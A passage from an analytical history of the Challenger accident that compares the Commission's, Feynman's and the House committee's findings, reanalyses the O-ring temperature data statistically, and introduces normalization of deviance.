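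NASA had also cut back its reporting requirements. Until March 1983, Marshall had to tell Level II about every problem with flight-critical hardware and about any trends. The program office then limited the requirement to parts that several Shuttle elements shared and to the connections between elements. The safety director at Johnson Space Center had proposed the change, and later said he had wanted to streamline the system. In 1984 and 1985 only one copy of Marshall's monthly list of open problems went to Johnson, to an engineer in the flight control division.

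The Commission thought a working safety program might have prevented the accident by noticing that field-joint damage had become much more common from the tenth flight onward. Bunn agreed that if his staff had assembled the data properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you."

But Thiokol had already seen this trend. Its August 1985 briefing in Washington included a chart, reproduced by the House Committee on Science and Technology, which stated that O-ring damage had become more frequent since the program adopted the new putty, higher leak-check pressures and more powerful motors. A safety office could have noticed the trend earlier, but once Thiokol had charted it, NASA lacked someone with the authority and the inclination to stop flying because of it. It is not clear that Bunn's staff could have filled that role. They had kept labeling the joint Criticality 1R, as if it had a dependable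 backup. Bunn called this "a sheer quality escape", NASA's term for an avoidable problem that its checks had missed.

Moore's testimony also complicates the Commission's statement that the people who decided to launch were unaware of the recent O-ring problems, because he knew about some of them. He remembered the July 1985 review at which Marshall described the damage on flight 51-B, including erosion of the secondary ring by "10 or 12 percent". He left believing that a higher leak-check pressure would minimize or eliminate the erosion. According to the Rogers Commission, nobody had told him that the higher pressure probably blew holes in the putty, that it was already in use on four nozzle joints, all of which had eroded, or that the field joint had no official backup.

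### Two findings that point in different directions

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident ended its chapter on the joint's history with six findings. The second was that nobody at NASA or Thiokol completely understood how the joint sealed until after Challenger was lost. The sixth was that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the correlation between O-ring damage and low temperature, and that neither organization had done one. Both already had the evidence needed for that analysis.

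The two findings are compatible, because an analyst can notice that damage is more common on cold flights without knowing why. But they lead to different judgments of the people involved. Working out how the joint sealed would have taken months of testing, whereas comparing damage with temperature required only records that Thiokol and Marshall already kept. Whether those records would have convinced anyone before the launch is disputed.

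Even a clear correlation would have shown only that cold made O-ring damage more likely, and every damaged joint until then had held. To conclude that the next cold launch might destroy the vehicle, a manager needed either to understand how the seal worked or to have a rule that unexplained damage to a critical part was reason enough to stop.

The Commission's fifth finding was that the August 1985 briefing should have led to immediate corrective action. This is its strongest criticism of NASA because it doesn't depend on a theory of the seal or an analysis of temperature. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the emphasis on poor communication, since the briefing took place at Headquarters. Both can be right only if the officials at the briefing failed to tell those who later approved the launch, or if people who heard the facts were also assured that it was safe to fly, as Moore was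 in July.

### Feynman: erosion as a clue

Feynman argued that erosion and blow-by were themselves warnings. The designers had not expected either, so the joint was behaving in a way that nobody fully understood and might depart further from the design on another flight. The damage varied between flights and between joints, and nobody could explain why. Officials nevertheless behaved as if they understood the damage, and offered each other logical-sounding arguments that often relied on the success of earlier flights.

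At a hearing in April 1986, Richard Feynman called flying with eroded O-rings "a kind of Russian roulette". He said that when the Shuttle flew with eroded rings and nothing happened, managers assumed the next flight was less risky and relaxed their standards a little. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The comparison is slightly unfair to NASA, because a roulette player already knows the odds, while NASA did not know how likely its boosters were to fail and could learn something, though very little, from each safe return.

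Feynman also objected to the phrase "a safety factor of three". Officials had used it because the erosion on flight 51-C reached about a third of the depth that, in his account, a ring could lose before it failed. He compared the ring to a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load, to allow for heavier traffic or hidden flaws in the steel. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it hasn't collapsed, because the design did not allow for any cracking. Likewise, the designers had not intended the O-rings to erode.

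Engineers do sometimes keep using damaged parts, and Feynman discussed one case, cracked turbine blades in the Shuttle's main engines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft engines, treated any crack as a failure. It was considering a rule that would count the time a crack takes to grow, but only if engineers had carefully analyzed that growth using proven models, within a known range of experience and in thoroughly tested materials. By that standard, a partly eroded ring could be acceptable if engineers knew how the erosion would progress. But Thiokol's erosion limit applied only to rings that had already sealed.

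He then examined the model behind that limit. Thiokol's analysts first calculated how much heat a jet of gas would deliver where it struck the ring, and Feynman thought the physics of this step reasonable. They then assumed that the depth of erosion depended only on that heat. On a logarithmic plot, data from a similar material fell roughly along a straight line, which corresponds to a formula of this kind:

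erosion = constant × heat^0.58

The exponent, 0.58, was the slope of the best-fitting line. It implies that doubling the heat increases erosion by about 50 percent, since 2^0.58 is about 1.5. The analysts then adjusted other numbers until the model matched the erosion they had seen.

Feynman had no great objection to building such a model, but he objected to believing its answer. As he had told Mulloy at a hearing, the data were so scattered that the real erosion could easily be double the prediction. For example, Thiokol's revised maximum for a nozzle joint was 0.070 inches, and double that is 0.140 inches, more than the 0.125 inches that a test ring had lost and still sealed. (Thiokol had called its earlier maximum conservative, so it may have allowed for some of this scatter.) The strength of the jet was also unpredictable because it depended on holes in the putty. Blow-by showed that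 a ring could fail to seal even if the gas had not eaten through it.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that, at NASA and its contractors, working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew on a flight at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

For the boosters, Feynman started with a count by Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Many of these were early failures of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature rocket. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Since the Shuttle had two boosters, its risk of a booster failure would be about double the rate for a single rocket.

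Estimates for the main engines varied just as widely:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of mission failure caused by the main engines |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Feynman, counting only faults not yet discovered | At least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

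Rocketdyne's engineers were more than 30 times as optimistic as Marshall's, so the table does not quite support a simple split between realistic engineers and optimistic managers. The difference suggests that it also mattered whose product people were judging.

NASA officials had defended their low estimate of the risk of failure by arguing that the records of unmanned rockets did not apply to the Shuttle. Because it carried people, they wrote, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and manned programs relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman asked why, in that case, the managers' estimate differed so much from the judgment of their own engineers. He thought managers were either exaggerating the Shuttle's reliability to protect its funding, or sincerely believed their estimate because they had lost touch with the people working on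 the hardware.

He also looked for the same weakness in other parts of the Shuttle program. He found that engineers had gradually relaxed the certification rules for the turbine blades as cracks appeared, much as the booster engineers had done with the O-rings. But he found no such decline in the flight software. An independent group tested each new version as a skeptical customer would, and programmers investigated the origin of every error it found. NASA therefore had a working example of how to maintain its standards but had not applied it to the boosters.

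### What 24 safe flights could show

The Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle before Challenger's last launch. A short calculation shows how little that record could say about the disputed figures. Suppose that every flight has the same chance of loss, p, and that the flights are independent. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^24. To find the highest loss rate compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

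p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The record therefore ruled out only loss rates above about 12 percent per flight, or roughly one in eight or nine. If the true rate had been 1 in 100, NASA would still have had a 79 percent chance of 24 safe flights. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been over 99.9 percent. An unbroken run was likely at either rate, so it gave little evidence of which estimate was right. NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss to rule out a rate of 1 in 100.

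Counting joints instead of flights makes the record look more impressive without changing the result. Thiokol had counted joints to justify flying without a dependable backup ring. The 24 flights had used 144 field joints, which limits the failure rate to about 2 percent per joint. Each flight had six field joints, so the limit is again about 12 percent per flight.

Even this weak limit assumes that conditions stayed the same, but they had changed. Only 15 of the flights had used the higher leak-check pressure in the field joints, and 15 safe flights exclude only rates above 18 percent. None had launched with joints colder than 53 °F. Without an assumption about how cold affected the seal, the record set no limit on the risk of launching at about 30 °F.

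These figures favor the optimists because they count only losses and leave out the eroded rings. Feynman pointed out that if failures were as rare as 1 in 100,000, almost every flight would be perfect, whereas a much riskier vehicle would show troubles and near failures within a reasonable number of trials, as the Shuttle repeatedly had.

### The House committee: poor technical decisions

The House Committee on Science and Technology held ten days of hearings with 60 witnesses and had access to the Commission's complete database. It accepted most of the Commission's findings, including that neither NASA nor Thiokol had fully understood how the joint worked. But it rejected poor communication as the underlying cause. It wrote that the fundamental problem was "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by top people at NASA and its contractor.

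The committee's main evidence was that every level of Shuttle management had received reports of the joint's flaws and of damage on earlier flights, and that Headquarters had been given at least one detailed briefing. It found no sign that middle managers had suppressed anything they thought significant. They had filtered the information by interpreting it for their superiors, and their interpretation was wrong. If anything, the committee thought NASA circulated too much information with too little indication of what was important.

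The committee listed seven poor decisions. NASA wrote a specification that did not properly allow for Florida's winter weather, and accepted the joint without enough testing. Managers then rejected the redesign John Miller's memos called for, and kept flying for more than four years without a new joint. They let Thiokol go on making motors without full-scale tests NASA had requested 14 months earlier. They also took a limit for erosion from a computer model instead of treating any erosion as a failure. Finally, Lawrence Mulloy described new damage as within the "experience base", and when damage exceeded all earlier cases, NASA expanded that base.

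The first two decisions came before there was any damage to misread. In November 1973, for example, a NASA team evaluating bids for the motor rejected proposals by two of Thiokol's competitors to fire test motors at 40 and 90 °F. The team expected normal changes in the weather to provide the same data. NASA then flew the shuttle after choosing not to test how the motor's seal behaved in the cold.

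The committee also viewed the Flight Readiness Review more favorably than the Commission did. Each review covered only what had deviated from expectations on the previous flight. Once engineers had declared erosion acceptable, it no longer counted as unexpected. The committee concluded that the review had worked as well as its design permitted, and it thought no procedure could make up for faulty engineering judgment.

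It even found an account of Moore, a senior official, hearing about new O-ring damage three days before the launch. Allan McDonald of Thiokol recalled Mulloy mentioning, at a meeting on 25 January 1986, that the flight before Challenger's had suffered O-ring erosion within the range of past experience. The Commission had found no technical issues in the record of that meeting, so if Mulloy made the remark, it apparently went unrecorded.

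The committee agreed that, on the night before the launch, Marshall should have told Aldrich and Moore about Thiokol's concerns. But it saw "no evidence" that doing so would have changed the outcome. That is too strong, because launch director Gene Thomas had testified, though in hindsight, that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53 °F limit. The committee also noted that if Thiokol's engineers had formally proposed a new launch criterion for joint temperature, Aldrich would have had to hear their case.

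It did think the engineers' objection should have stopped the launch, because Thiokol's seal expert had evidence he considered conclusive and NASA should have accepted his opinion "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". This standard rightly puts the burden of proof on NASA, but it would not have settled the argument that night. Mulloy believed he had contrary evidence, including the laboratory tests at 30 °F.

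The committee was not entirely consistent about its main conclusion. In its introduction to the accident, it wrote that the decision to launch had suffered equally from missing information, misinterpretation and a complex interplay of personalities, but in its conclusions it said that technical managers "failed to understand or fully accept the seriousness of the problem". The word "or" leaves open whether they lacked understanding or ignored what they knew.

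The committee pointed to money and the launch schedule to explain why managers had not acted. It found that NASA had put meeting schedules and cutting costs ahead of safety, and that its goal of 24 flights a year had created pressure throughout the agency. The committee accepted that Congress and the White House had contributed to that pressure. Since July 1983, Thiokol's contract had tied its fee to keeping costs down and allowed penalties for late deliveries or for an accident caused by the boosters. At the time of the accident, the company stood to earn probably about $75 million in fees. A fee that large makes a financial motive plausible, but it does not show that money swayed anyone's judgment of the seal.

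### Where the accounts agree and differ

According to all three accounts, the joint was badly designed, nobody fully understood it, and the damage already seen should have led to action. None offers the lack of understanding as an excuse, because unexplained damage was itself a reason to stop flying or repair the joint. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent investigations would be, because Feynman was a member of the Commission and the House committee worked largely from the Commission's evidence.

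The official accounts differ over what would have prevented the accident. The Commission wanted better reporting and a safety office independent of the people building the hardware. The House committee thought better reporting would only have passed the same mistaken judgment to more people. Feynman mainly blamed NASA for repeatedly relaxing its standards to match the damage, which could happen even if everyone knew about the damage.

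The House committee's explanation fits 1984 and 1985 better, because Headquarters repeatedly heard about the damage and accepted Marshall's assurance that it was safe to fly. The Commission's explanation fits the night before the launch better, because by then Thiokol's engineers had recommended a specific temperature limit, and Aldrich and Moore never heard about that recommendation.

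## 1986 to 2008: could the flight data have shown the danger of cold?

The claim that a careful analysis would have linked O-ring damage to cold rests on two plots in the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Both show the number of damage incidents (erosion, blow-by or excessive heating) on each flight against the calculated temperature of the field joints at launch. The first plot contains only the seven flights with field-joint damage. Flight 51-C, at 53 °F, had three incidents and 61-A, at 75 °F, had two. The five flights between them had one each, so the points form a shallow U with no obvious trend. The second plot adds the flights without damage, all of which had joints at 66 °F or warmer.

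| Joint temperature (°F) | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 51-C | |
| 57 | 41-B | |
| 58 | 61-C | |
| 63 | 41-C | |
| 66 | | STS-1 |
| 67 | | STS-6, 51-A, 51-D |
| 68 | | STS-5 |
| 69 | | STS-3 |
| 70 | STS-2, 41-D | STS-9, 51-G |
| 72 | | STS-7 |
| 73 | | STS-8 |
| 75 | 61-A | 51-B |
| 76 | | 51-I, 61-B |
| 78 | | 41-G |
| 79 | | 51-J |
| 81 | | 51-F |

(For STS-3 and 41-G the table follows the reprint in the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), because one copy of the Commission's list appears to misprint them. Both flights were warm in either version.)

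The undamaged flights matter because they show how many launches there were at each temperature. The seven damaged flights were split almost evenly, with four launched below 65 °F and three at 66 °F or above. Those four were the only launches the Shuttle had made below 65 °F, while the Commission counted 20 flights at 66 °F and above. Its 20 include the Shuttle's fourth flight, whose boosters nobody inspected, so the damage rate for the warmer flights should be 3 of 19, or 16 percent.

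A single warm flight, 61-A, also did much to hide the pattern in the first plot. In *Challenger*, a teaching note from the University of Waterloo, Cherry asks whether people would have read the plot correctly if 61-A had had one damaged ring instead of two. They might have, because the plot would then have shown three incidents at the coldest launch and one at each of the others.

The Commission concluded that damage was almost certain below 65 °F. All four flights launched below that temperature had damage, but four flights are too few to support the conclusion. If the true rate of damage below 65 °F had been 47 percent, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of damage on all four.

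### Could the pattern be chance?

The arithmetic in this part uses the Commission's table but is not the Commission's own. Suppose temperature made no difference, so that the seven damaged flights were a random selection from the 23. There are 8,855 possible groups of four flights, and 35 of them consist entirely of damaged ones. The chance that the four coldest flights would be such a group is therefore

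35 / 8,855 ≈ 0.4%

However, all four cold launches came after technicians had raised the pressure of the field-joint leak check to 200 psi, which may have caused damage by blowing holes in the putty. A comparison across all 23 flights could therefore blame the cold for an effect of the pressure. Keeping only the 15 flights at 200 psi leaves six damaged flights, including the same four cold ones:

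15 / 1,365 ≈ 1.1%

Both figures somewhat overstate the evidence, because people chose the 65 °F cutoff after seeing the data, and it falls where it best separates the flights. A test that ranks all the flights by temperature needs no cutoff. It measures the chance that a random set of flights would be as cold, taken together, as the damaged ones. That chance is about 2 percent for all 23 flights and under 1 percent for the 15 at the higher pressure.

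The link with cold was probably real, and the leak check does not explain it. But an engineer in 1985 would also have been considering the putty, the leak check, the position of the joint and the fit of the metal. Anyone who tests that many possible causes has a fair chance of getting a 2 percent result by luck.

### From damage to disaster

Showing that cold made damage more common would not have told anyone how likely Challenger was to be lost. Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley tried to estimate that in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), using the 23 flights and a method called logistic regression. In its simplest form the model is

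ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × t

where p is the probability of damage and t is the joint temperature. The left side, the logarithm of the odds, can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. A negative b means that damage becomes more likely as the joint gets colder. The analyst chooses the a and b that make the observed record most probable.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, had worked through a model of this kind a year earlier in an appendix, *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure for the National Space Transportation System*. It stressed that the example was only an illustration of the process. For erosion of the primary ring in one field joint, after a leak check at 200 psi, it found

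ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

Each 10 °F drop in temperature multiplies the odds of erosion by about 5.5. The formula gives a 13 percent chance of erosion per joint at 60 °F and a 95 percent chance at 31 °F, the temperature the Commission gave for Challenger. The 90 percent interval at 31 °F is wide, from about 50 percent to nearly 100 percent. The effect of temperature was statistically significant, since the interval for the slope, from −0.28 to −0.06, excludes zero. Leak-check pressure had no statistically significant effect, which the National Research Council found curious because the Commission had blamed that pressure for erosion.

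To get from erosion to the loss of the vehicle, the Council multiplied a chain of probabilities for each joint:

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The primary ring erodes | 0.95 | The formula above, at 31 °F |
| Gas passes it, given erosion | 0.292 | 7 of 24 eroded rings, field and nozzle joints together |
| The secondary ring erodes too | 0.286 | 2 of 7 cases |
| The secondary ring then fails | q | Unknown, since none had ever failed |

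The first three numbers multiply to about 0.079, so a flight with six field joints has a probability of at least one failure equal to

1 − (1 − 0.079q)^6

The result is about 11 percent if q, the chance that a secondary ring fails once it starts to erode, is 0.25, and 39 percent if such a ring always fails. For q = 0.25, the Council gives a 90 percent interval of 1 to 12 percent, and its central estimate is oddly close to the top. The flight record could not narrow the range from 11 to 39 percent, because it contained no failures from which to estimate q.

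Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the probability of a catastrophic failure was at least 13 percent at 31 °F, and that waiting for 60 °F would have cut it to about 2 percent. To express their uncertainty about the 31 °F estimate, they also calculated a distribution for the probability, with a mean of at least 16 percent and a median of at least 13 percent. By these estimates, the launch would still probably have succeeded, but a 13 percent risk is far above the 1 in 100 that Feynman heard from working engineers.

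The results also depend on what counts as damage. The Council's formula covers erosion, so it treats 61-A as an undamaged flight, although soot had passed two of its field-joint rings. That removes the warmest damaged flight, the one people at the launch conference used to argue against an effect of temperature. Refitting the equation to the same 23 flights with those two joints included, and without a term for pressure, gives

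ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.1 − 0.116t

In this version, cold still raises the chance of damage per joint, from about 13 percent at 60 °F to 82 percent at 31 °F. The other version also gives about 13 percent at 60 °F, but 95 percent at 31 °F. The two agree closely at temperatures where flight data constrain them and diverge where there were no flights.

### Twenty-two degrees below the coldest flight

The inspected flights ranged from 53 to 81 °F, so a prediction for 31 °F has to extrapolate 22 degrees below the coldest of them. *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated With Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (1991) discusses the case as an example of how difficult it is to predict beyond the range of the data.

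One difficulty is that an analyst has to choose the equation as well as the numbers in it. In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, Draper (1995) uses the Shuttle as one example of a common mistake. Analysts search for the equation that fits best, then calculate their uncertainty as if they knew that equation to be true. The interval they report allows for doubt about a and b but not about the shape of the curve, so it is usually too narrow. In another of Draper's examples, forecasts from ten economic models implied that oil would cost about $27 to $51 a barrel in 1986, but the actual price was about $13. Likewise, the Council's interval of 50 to 100 percent at 31 °F is valid only if the curve keeps the same form for another 22 degrees.

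Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, thought logistic regression was inherently unsuited to what they called an "enormous extrapolation". They proposed using experts' estimates of how likely damage was to extend the data to colder temperatures. For a given temperature, their method gives a probability of damage under each assumption about how strongly cold affects the ring, and the decision-maker chooses which probability to use. This usefully makes the engineering judgment explicit. But people disagreed about that judgment in January 1986, and Roger Boisjoly and Lawrence Mulloy would have given the method very different inputs.

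The assumption that cold never makes a joint safer is enough to say something about 31 °F without choosing a curve. Damage at that temperature must then be at least as likely as it was on the four cold flights, so the 47 percent calculated earlier is a rough lower limit for Challenger too, though still a slightly generous one because of the cutoff. But the assumption sets no upper limit on the chance that a joint fails completely. The four cold flights all returned safely, and a joint 22 degrees colder might have been only a little worse or certain to fail.

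The Council's calculation also left out the mechanism that worried Boisjoly. It used the same 29 percent chance of blow-by after erosion at every temperature, because the flights showed no significant change between 53 and 81 °F. Boisjoly argued that severe cold would delay the seal and so make blow-by much more likely, but no flight had been cold enough to test that. The Council suggested that erosion might cause blow-by, whereas Boisjoly thought that a ring that sealed late would let gas past and erode as a result. A formula can fit the past flights under either explanation, but the results on a much colder day could be very different depending on which is right.

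### The cold ground tests

The Commission's table includes three motors colder than 53 °F, but they were ground tests. They were fired at 40, 45 and 49 °F without any anomaly. None of the 11 test motors in the table had field-joint damage, although eight were fired at 61 °F or below.

Most accounts of the accident understate how strongly the cool motor tests count against cold as the sole cause of the damage. The eight cool tests had three field joints each and the four cold flights had six each, so both groups had 24 joints. Five joints were damaged on the flights and none in the tests. If flights and tests were equally hard on the joints, all five damaged joints would be from flights only about 2.5 percent of the time. Temperatures in this range were therefore probably not enough to damage a ring by themselves, and the flights must have differed from the tests in some other way.

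The link between cold and damage also weakens when the test firings are pooled with the flights. Damage then occurred in 4 of 12 firings below 65 °F and 3 of 22 above it. If temperature made no difference, at least four of the seven damaged firings would still fall below 65 °F about 18 percent of the time. The evidence for an effect of cold therefore depends heavily on whether the test motors belong in the comparison.

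Edward Tufte, a Yale professor known for his books on displaying data, gave little weight to the test firings on the ground. In *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, Tufte (1997) wrote that the tests were perhaps better than nothing, but that this was "all it is better than", because the motors were strapped to horizontal stands and never went through a real flight. Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) replied that the tests were harsher than a launch. They argued that a motor on its side sags out of round, which changes the gap in the joints, and that it bounces as it burns, which stresses the joints for the full two minutes instead of the first few seconds. They estimated that the rings of four test motors were at 47 to 50 °F, and counted those firings as evidence that a joint could hold below 53 °F.

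They may be right about the mechanical loads, but hot gas could reach the rings less easily in a test than in flight, because workers had filled the holes in the putty. The Commission also found that NASA had never required the test motors to match the flight configuration. The tests support the view that an O-ring at about 47 °F can seal when the putty is in good condition, but they offer little evidence that a ring at 31 °F would seal behind putty with a hole in it.

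### Tufte's charge against the engineers

Tufte blamed the decision to launch on a failure to assess the link between cool temperatures and earlier damage. He thought Thiokol's engineers had the right theory but supported it with the wrong charts. They had faxed 13 charts to NASA the evening before the launch. One listed O-ring damage in detail, without temperatures. Another listed temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights, 51-C and 61-A, along with those for four test motors and the forecast for Challenger. No chart showed damage and temperature together for the whole flight record.

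This selection made the engineers' case easy to attack, because one flight was cold, the other was warm and both had blow-by. The damage chart also omitted 61-C, which had landed less than two weeks earlier. That flight had launched at 58 °F, the third-coldest launch so far, and had an eroded field-joint O-ring. Including it would have helped the engineers' argument.

Tufte instead listed all the flights in order of temperature and gave each a damage score that reflected severity. His scatterplot of the scores extends from the warmest launch down to the forecast of 26 to 29 °F, with a wide gap between the forecast and 51-C, the coldest earlier launch. The forecast was 5.7 standard deviations below the average temperature of earlier launches. He thought nobody would have dared to launch after seeing such a plot.

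The plot is persuasive partly because of a single flight. Tufte gave 51-C a score of 11. Of the other six damaged flights, five scored 4 and 41-C scored 2, so a launch at 57 °F scored the same as one at 75 °F. The flights clearly show that damage was more frequent in the cold, but only 51-C suggests that it was also more severe. Tufte strengthened that impression by writing that 51-C's secondary rings had eroded. Only one secondary ring was affected, and it was heated but lost no rubber.

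Tufte did correct a widespread mistake about the Commission's first plot. In the introduction that Cherry reprints, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley say that this plot of damaged flights was important in the launch conference. According to Tufte, two members of the Commission's staff drew it after the accident to illustrate that night's poor reasoning. He is very probably right, because the 13 charts survive and the plot is not among them. People at the conference had temperatures for only two flights, so they did not look at seven damaged flights and overlook the undamaged ones.

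### The reply

Robison and colleagues answered that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's plot, because they knew only those two ring temperatures. Boisjoly had asked for the air temperature at every launch in September 1985 but had not received them. Even with the air temperatures, someone would have had to calculate how warm the rings were. On 51-C the air was at 64 °F at launch, but the rings were at 53 °F after several cold days on the pad. If the engineers had plotted air temperatures that evening, 51-C, their most important flight, would have appeared 11 degrees warmer and blended in with the others.

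This is a good defense of the individual engineers, although Boisjoly, one of the writers, was defending his own conduct. It is a weaker defense of Thiokol and Marshall. Robison and colleagues say that calculating every ring temperature would have taken too much time for a variable nobody thought relevant. But Thiokol had told Marshall in February 1985 that low temperature made blow-by more likely, and the two organizations then had almost a year to do the calculation.

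They also accused Tufte of mixing ring temperatures for 51-C and 61-A with air temperatures for the other flights. Their paper gives separate air and ring figures for only those two flights, so it does not prove the accusation. Tufte took his temperatures from the official record, where the Commission labels them all as joint temperatures. If the accusation is correct, the Commission's second plot and the statistical models contain the same error.

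Their third and more serious objection is that Tufte's score combined blow-by with erosion and heating. The engineers were worried about blow-by because it showed that a ring had sealed late or not at all. A ring can erode and still seal perfectly, so a plot of total damage does not measure the danger Boisjoly had in mind.

The flight record held little evidence about whether cold caused blow-by in field joints, which had occurred on only two of the 23 flights, at 53 and 75 °F. Even if temperature made no difference, there was about a 32 percent chance that at least one of those two would be among the four coldest flights. The engineers therefore could not have shown a statistical link between cold and blow-by, the kind of damage they feared, however well they drew the chart. Their evidence was the difference in soot between the two flights. On 61-A, the warmer flight, the soot was light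 gray instead of black, and its arcs of 30 to 40 degrees were less than half as long as those on 51-C. Boisjoly could interpret that difference because he had a theory about how cold delayed the seal.

Robison and colleagues' account of the damage is also incomplete. They write that nine successful launches followed the erosion on STS-2, and their list of seven troublesome flights omits 41-B and 41-C. Those were two of the four cold launches, and the erosion on 41-B led NASA to formally accept burned rings for the first time, in 1984. Omitting them makes the damage look more random than it was and hides much of the pattern that Tufte wanted the engineers to see.

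Robison and colleagues also disputed what the engineers had been trying to prove. In their account, the engineers argued that nobody knew the full cause of the damage, that the joint was already unsafe and that NASA should not fly it outside the conditions it had survived. They did not claim to have established that cold caused the damage. They would have preferred to stop all launches until the joint was fixed, but NASA had decided in August 1985 to keep flying, so they could only argue for a temperature limit, and 53 °F was the lowest temperature in their experience. Arguing against a launch outside that experience did not require a trend line. Tufte made the same point when he wrote that the launch was completely outside the database of earlier flights.

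### What a good plot could have shown that night

A complete plot would have helped the engineers by weakening the objection about 61-A, since it would have shown that only 3 of 19 warm flights had damage, compared with all four cold ones. It would also have shown how far the forecast was below 53 °F, a gap that is harder to dismiss on a graph than in a sentence. Thiokol's managers would then have had difficulty justifying the launch by calling the temperature data inconclusive.

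It is less clear that the plot would have stopped them. They had already accepted in the caucus that cold might cause some damage, and were relying on spare rubber and the secondary ring. A plot showing that damage was likely would not have contradicted that reasoning. All four cold flights had landed safely, including 61-C ten days earlier, and Marshall could have cited them as evidence that a joint could survive the cold. Tufte's certainty that nobody would have launched is therefore unjustified, although a manager who was already hesitating might have changed his mind.

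An estimated probability might have had more effect than a plot, since 13 percent is hard to call an acceptable risk. But NASA's managers were not used to basing decisions on probabilities. "Statistics don't count for anything," Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), an article on NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis. The managers would probably have asked where the number came from, and an honest answer would have included a guess about the secondary ring.

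Making that guess required knowledge of how the joint worked. The National Research Council listed evidence available before the accident that could have helped someone estimate q, the chance that the secondary ring would fail. This evidence came from engineers' understanding of the seal rather than from counts of damaged flights. It included the joint's Criticality 1 label, Boisjoly's warning that the outcome would be a "jump ball", Thiokol's estimate of how the secondary ring's chance of sealing fell after ignition, and the chart on slower sealing from the night before the launch.

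But that understanding was incomplete too. Thiokol's bench tests, taken alone, suggested that field joints should leak even on ordinary days, but in flight they did not. Gas pressure was evidently helping the rings to seal, and nobody knew how cold it had to be before they sealed too late. Statistics could have shown that damage was already more common in the cold. They could not have identified the temperature at which the rings would seal too late, but the pattern was a good reason to find it before launching in colder weather.

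## Since 1988: normalization of deviance, its critics and the loss of Columbia

After the official investigations, researchers who study organizations took up the case. They were more interested in why competent people had kept accepting burned O-rings for four years than in who had made which mistake on the night before the launch.

William Starbuck and Frances Milliken offered an early answer in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988). They argued that repeated success changes people's beliefs about their chance of succeeding again, and that people get used to conditions that once worried them. Engineers and managers, who have partly different goals, keep adjusting the system as they try to learn from experience. Starbuck and Milliken called this fine-tuning and argued that it makes success less likely and continues until something serious fails.

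NASA (2013) published a similar account of its own history, comparing it to a swinging pendulum. Reviews and cross-checks make a system dependable but expensive, so people under pressure to save money cut them back, and the checks return after something fails. The account cites Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote about design failures, for the point that success encourages engineers to reduce safety margins.

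Invented numbers show why a good record gives so little warning of this. Suppose the risk of losing a vehicle starts at 1 in 1,000 per flight and doubles after every ten flights because managers keep trimming checks. By the last ten of 50 flights it has reached 1.6 percent, or about 1 in 60. The chance that all 50 flights return safely is

0.999^10 × 0.998^10 × 0.996^10 × 0.992^10 × 0.984^10 ≈ 0.73

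The managers would therefore probably see an unbroken record while the risk rose sixteenfold.

Parts of the Shuttle's history fit Starbuck and Milliken's account well. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring Marshall to report every problem with flight-critical hardware to Level II, and it cut its safety staff while launching more often. The O-rings fit less well, because hot gas, rather than a choice to save money, removed their safety margin. Marshall had even raised the leak-check pressure to make the joint safer. Engineers decided that the remaining margin was enough. Starbuck and Milliken explain why people might feel confident in such a decision, but not how a group of engineers reached it repeatedly.

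### From surprise to baseline

The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to explain those decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996. She used the Commission's records in the National Archives, including more than 9,000 pages of interviews, and in 1992 began interviewing key participants herself. She found that many of the assumptions she had taken from the Commission and the press were mistaken.

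Vaughan called what she found the normalization of deviance. The deviance she described was mainly in the hardware. The joint departed from its predicted performance, and engineers used the official procedure to reclassify the departure as acceptable. In her view, the engineers were conforming to procedure. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’* defines the term as the process by which departures from norms, in this case safety protocols, become ingrained, which could be misread to mean that people were cutting corners.

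In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) summarized the sequence for wildland firefighters. Engineers inspected a returned booster, found damage that the design did not allow, and at first treated it as a sign of danger. After analysis, they concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, partly because a second ring backed up the first. They then recorded it as an acceptable risk and recommended the next launch. From then on, they compared new damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan thought the first acceptance, after the second Shuttle flight, was the critical one because it set the precedent. A manager told her that "you can't go back" once you have accepted a first anomaly.

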